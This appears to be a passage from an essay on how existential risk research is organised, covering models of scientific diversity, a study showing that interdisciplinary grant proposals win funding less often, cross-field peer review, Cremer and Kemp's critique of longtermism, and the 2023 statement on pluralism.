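Wu and O'Connor find this trade-off between speed and accuracy in most of the models. It is less clear how far groups should be kept apart. In one experiment, six-person teams whose members saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. In another, poorly connected groups were worse at solving problems. Other researchers have questioned how robust the original modelling result is.

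In the models, stubbornness, mild confirmation bias and distrust between groups can all preserve variety. Injustice can too, as when a powerful group ignores evidence from marginalised colleagues. Wu and O'Connor reject several of these mechanisms as impractical or unethical to promote. They see more promise in having funders coordinate research topics, requiring companies to share their research, and promoting work by marginalised scholars. Funders matter here because a scientist who tests an unpromising theory is worse off for it, while the whole community benefits. This supports Currie's view that researchers left to their own incentives explore too little.

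But the models assume that scientists can see whether each attempt succeeded. Researchers can get that feedback when they test edible microbes or an AI safeguard, but not when they estimate the chance of human extinction, so more exploration there might produce many estimates and no way to choose between them. The case for variety is therefore strongest where researchers can test their ideas reasonably soon.

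### What interdisciplinary work costs

Interdisciplinary researchers have long complained that their proposals are less likely to win funding. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) tested this in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, using all 18,476 proposals, both funded and rejected, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme covers every academic field.

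Applicants chose from 1,238 codes for research fields and gave each one a percentage weight. Bromham and colleagues converted these weights into a score from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mix of very different fields. A project by biologists and artists would score higher than one by biochemists and geneticists. They borrowed the formula from ecologists, who use it to measure the diversity of species in a place.

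Funding became less likely as the score rose. The fitted curve can be written as

P(funded) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.355 + 0.403 × D))

where D is the score. It gives a 20.5 per cent chance of funding at a score of 0 and 14.7 per cent at a score of 1. On average, an applicant would need about five proposals to win a single-field grant and about seven to win one with the widest possible mix. If every proposal takes the same effort, the interdisciplinary grant would have to be worth about 40 per cent more to the applicant to justify applying.

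The pattern held after controlling for the year, the main research field, the type of institution and the number of lead investigators. It also appeared in nearly every field. If the only cause were that researchers from successful fields lowered their chances by joining those from less successful ones, some fields should have gained from the mixing. Proposals with more lead investigators did slightly better, so large teams do not explain the pattern either.

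The study doesn't show why interdisciplinary proposals did worse. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer suggests that reviewers from a single discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a project would combine its parts. The proposals may also have been weaker on average. Bromham and colleagues point out that interdisciplinary teams need time to build relationships and a shared language, and may produce fewer of the results that assessors count. They also report that studies have reached different conclusions about whether interdisciplinary research has more long-term influence than other research.

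A funder who wants more joint work on existential risk would therefore do better to start by recruiting reviewers with experience across fields than by setting a quota. If the original reviewers were right about the quality of the proposals, a quota would lead the funder to pay for weak research.

### Checking work that no single reviewer understands

Suppose a paper combines results from five fields, and each part has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious error. The chance of at least one error is 41 per cent. A journal sends the paper to two reviewers, who find every error in their own fields and none in the others. The chance that an error remains is still 27 per cent.

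Even five specialist reviewers could miss an error in how the parts fit together. In the example of pandemic hunger, an epidemiologist and an engineer could use different but sensible definitions of staff absence and get a wrong answer when they combine their results. An editor could ask one more reviewer to check only whether each result means the same thing to the people who produced it and the people who use it. This would make publication slower and more expensive, which is another drawback of combining disciplines.

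In their review of probability estimates, Beard and colleagues also found that existential risk researchers often cite estimates based on poorly applied methods even when more robust ones exist. Researchers widely cite an estimate of the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions that is higher than most others and that volcanologists often consider pessimistic. Several sources also cite a 2006 working paper for an estimate of existential risk based on the likelihood of intelligent life on other planets. Its author never published it, and no version was available online at the time of the review.

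One reason may be that a famous person's guess is easy to quote. According to Beard and colleagues, people often seem readier to accept a known individual's judgement than a group judgement that includes that person's views. An estimate can also change meaning as people repeat it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6, which includes outcomes that humanity survives. *Democratising Risk* notes that the media have repeatedly reported this figure as the chance of human extinction.

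The volcano example supports having specialists review work that draws on their field. A volcanologist who read a draft could have pointed out that the estimate was unusually high, without joining the project or learning anything about nuclear war or AI. Researchers who work across many risks need this kind of review more than specialists do, because they use more numbers that they can't check themselves.

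### The dispute over a dominant approach

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the field's problems begin with its moral assumptions. In 2021 Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were criticising their own field. They call its original approach "techno-utopian". It combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism with strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people may have a duty to choose the option with the best expected effects on the far future.

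Cremer and Kemp cite citation counts as part of their evidence that this approach dominates. By May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together had 1,046 citations, while a 2018 paper proposing an alternative framework had 24. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and it exaggerates the gap because the older papers had more time to collect citations. Adjusted for age, Bostrom's papers averaged about 39 citations a year each and the alternative 8, still a fivefold difference. Cremer and Kemp also point to the field's dependence on a few very wealthy donors and its concentration in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area.

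A researcher's moral assumptions can affect what counts as a risk. Bostrom's later definition treats a permanent failure to reach a very high level of technology as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they doubt that most people would agree. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that this doesn't make the approach wrong, but they think it is risky for a field whose advice affects everyone to rely on an uncommon view.

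They also object to how the approach uses expected value. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future, a population figure they quote from Bostrom. The expected number of future people is then 10⁵², and lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10³⁰ would be worth 10²² lives, over a trillion times the present world population. On this reasoning, almost any speculative danger could take priority over saving people today.

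Another complaint is that writers who regard technological progress as essential or unstoppable tend to recommend making a dangerous technology safer and seldom consider banning it. Cremer and Kemp offer weather modification as a counterexample to the view that progress can't be stopped. The United States tried to use it as a weapon in the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty against hostile uses seems to have curtailed further research. This one case counts against the assumption that states always build whatever gives them an advantage, but it doesn't show that a ban would work for AI or biotechnology, which have many more profitable uses.

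Cremer and Kemp propose several changes:

- separate the ethics of extinction and of different possible societies from the scientific study of what could cause a catastrophe
- use newer methods of risk assessment, which consider how vulnerable and exposed a society is as well as what might strike it
- bring a wider range of people into the field
- make decisions about its policy recommendations more democratic.

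Separating ethics from risk analysis would be useful, because two researchers could then agree on the chance of a nuclear famine while disagreeing about the value of people not yet born. It is also a form of specialisation, since the two need different skills. The separation can't be complete, though, because risk analysis will always involve some value judgements, as Cremer and Kemp accept.

Their case is weaker as an explanation of errors in existing research. They agree that many moral theories treat extinction as bad, so a change of moral theory might make little difference to work on asteroid orbits or vaccines. It would matter much more to decisions about whether to slow AI development or accept mass surveillance to prevent attacks. Public deliberation is suited to decisions like these, but it can't establish how much soot a burning city would produce.

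### The 2023 statement on pluralism

The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023) came out of a workshop in May 2023 linked to the Oxford and Cambridge institutes where Cremer and Kemp had worked. Its 18 signatories, including Beard and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, disagreed about methods, evidence and ethics but still thought they gained from belonging to one community.

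The signatories gave four main reasons for supporting a variety of approaches: the evidence is too sparse to justify relying on one, disagreement can lead to ideas that nobody would have had alone, broad coalitions can achieve more politically, and nobody can be certain which moral theory is correct. They wanted more work from neglected disciplines, such as political science, archaeology and anthropology, and more participation from outside the United States and northern Europe. They also wanted to reduce the power that a few funders have over which approaches get support. They accepted that all this would take time and money and make it harder for the field to agree.

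Seven of the signatories were at Oxford or Cambridge, so even the supporters of wider participation came largely from the field's traditional centres. Many of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament also had links to effective altruism. Neither fact shows how many researchers come from each discipline, which a funder would need to know before deciding which to support.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, found the statement too vague. One asked which approaches deserved more attention and which should stay on the margins. Another argued that everyone already thinks some kinds of diversity are good and others bad, so a general call for more has no content unless it includes a way to tell them apart. Taken literally, he wrote, the claim that differences are a strength would mean recruiting more homophobes. A further objection was that selecting for more qualities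 at once means selecting less strictly for each, including research quality.

Gideon Futerman, the statement's principal author, replied that it had to be vague to win support from people who disagreed, and that he hoped it would start a discussion. He would exclude racists because they would keep others from taking part, but he expected the community to negotiate its other boundaries over time. He also questioned whether existing quality criteria identify the most useful research, and suggested a funding lottery for every proposal that meets a minimum standard.

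He also gave examples of neglected approaches, such as mapping the causes that several catastrophes share or studying the organisations that create the most risk. He thought that researchers on AI and on geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate) would have considered pausing AI development much earlier if they had talked to each other more.

These examples are more persuasive than the statement, because others can check whether a map of shared causes reveals a defence that separate studies missed. But they don't provide a general test for which approaches should be included, and a lottery only leaves that decision to whoever sets the minimum standard. Funders could partly address this by supporting an unfamiliar approach for a few years, on condition that its supporters say in advance what result would count as failure.

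Giving more people a say may not be enough either. A commenter describing discussions inside the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote that its louder unorthodox groups crowd out quieter ones. A community that drops its dominant approach could end up with a few alternatives whose supporters are the most assertive.

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's (GCRI) own statement, Baum, Barrett and their colleague McKenna Fitzgerald value the study of many ethical views but reject those that favour increasing the risk of a global catastrophe. They also show how people with different values can work together. Their colleague Andrea Owe is an ecocentrist, someone whose ultimate goal is for ecosystems to flourish. She hopes that humanity will one day spread ecosystems across the cosmos, which gives her a reason to join her utilitarian colleagues in trying to prevent global catastrophe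 now. They have written papers together without taking a position on which moral view is right.

That solution works because both views recommend the same action. It would not help a government decide whether to protect a forest or clear it to grow food after a disaster.

### Methods, disciplines, values and people

People who call for diversity often mean several things at once, and each needs its own argument. A variety of methods is useful because methods can fail in different ways. Crater counts and telescope surveys are prone to different errors, so when they give similar impact rates, researchers can be more confident in both. This is true even if the researchers share a discipline, a nationality and a moral outlook.

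Different disciplines are necessary when researchers in one field need a result that only another field can supply. A climate modeller who wants to estimate a famine needs a crop scientist, whether or not the two agree about ethics. A political scientist could not supply the missing result.

People's values affect which losses they count and which risks they accept. A utilitarian and an ecocentrist who use the same orbital data should get the same probability of an asteroid impact, so including both would not make that estimate more accurate, but it could change a decision about what to protect.

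One argument for including a wider range of people is fairness, because everyone is exposed to these risks and has an interest in how governments respond. People from different places may also know facts that outsiders miss. In some of the models that Wu and O'Connor review, members of mixed groups also conform less and so test more theories. But researchers from ten countries who all trained in the same methods could easily make the same mistakes.

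### How well the case for specialisation holds up

Separate disciplines can protect variety in methods as well as limit it. Wu and O'Connor cite Paul Smaldino and O'Connor, who argue that disciplinary boundaries preserve different methods because people tend to conform to those around them. If every researcher on existential risk joined one interdisciplinary community, they might all adopt the same methods and assumptions. Cremer and Kemp's complaint suggests something like this has already happened, since the approach they criticise spread within a field that was interdisciplinary from the start.

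This is an advantage of having four separate institutes, as is the time they would save on building teams and agreeing on terms. The main disadvantage is that specialists have little reason to look for problems outside the core of their own field, because journals and departments reward work on that core. A risk that falls between two fields may therefore have no one whose career depends on studying it.

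Smaldino and O'Connor also consider contact between disciplines important, and funders could provide it without merging the disciplines. For example, a funder could pay a nuclear strategist to spend one day a week with AI evaluators while keeping a post in a security studies department. The strategist would still use the methods of security studies and face criticism from others in the field. But this would work only if the department counted the joint research towards promotion, and the incentives Currie describes give it little reason to do so.
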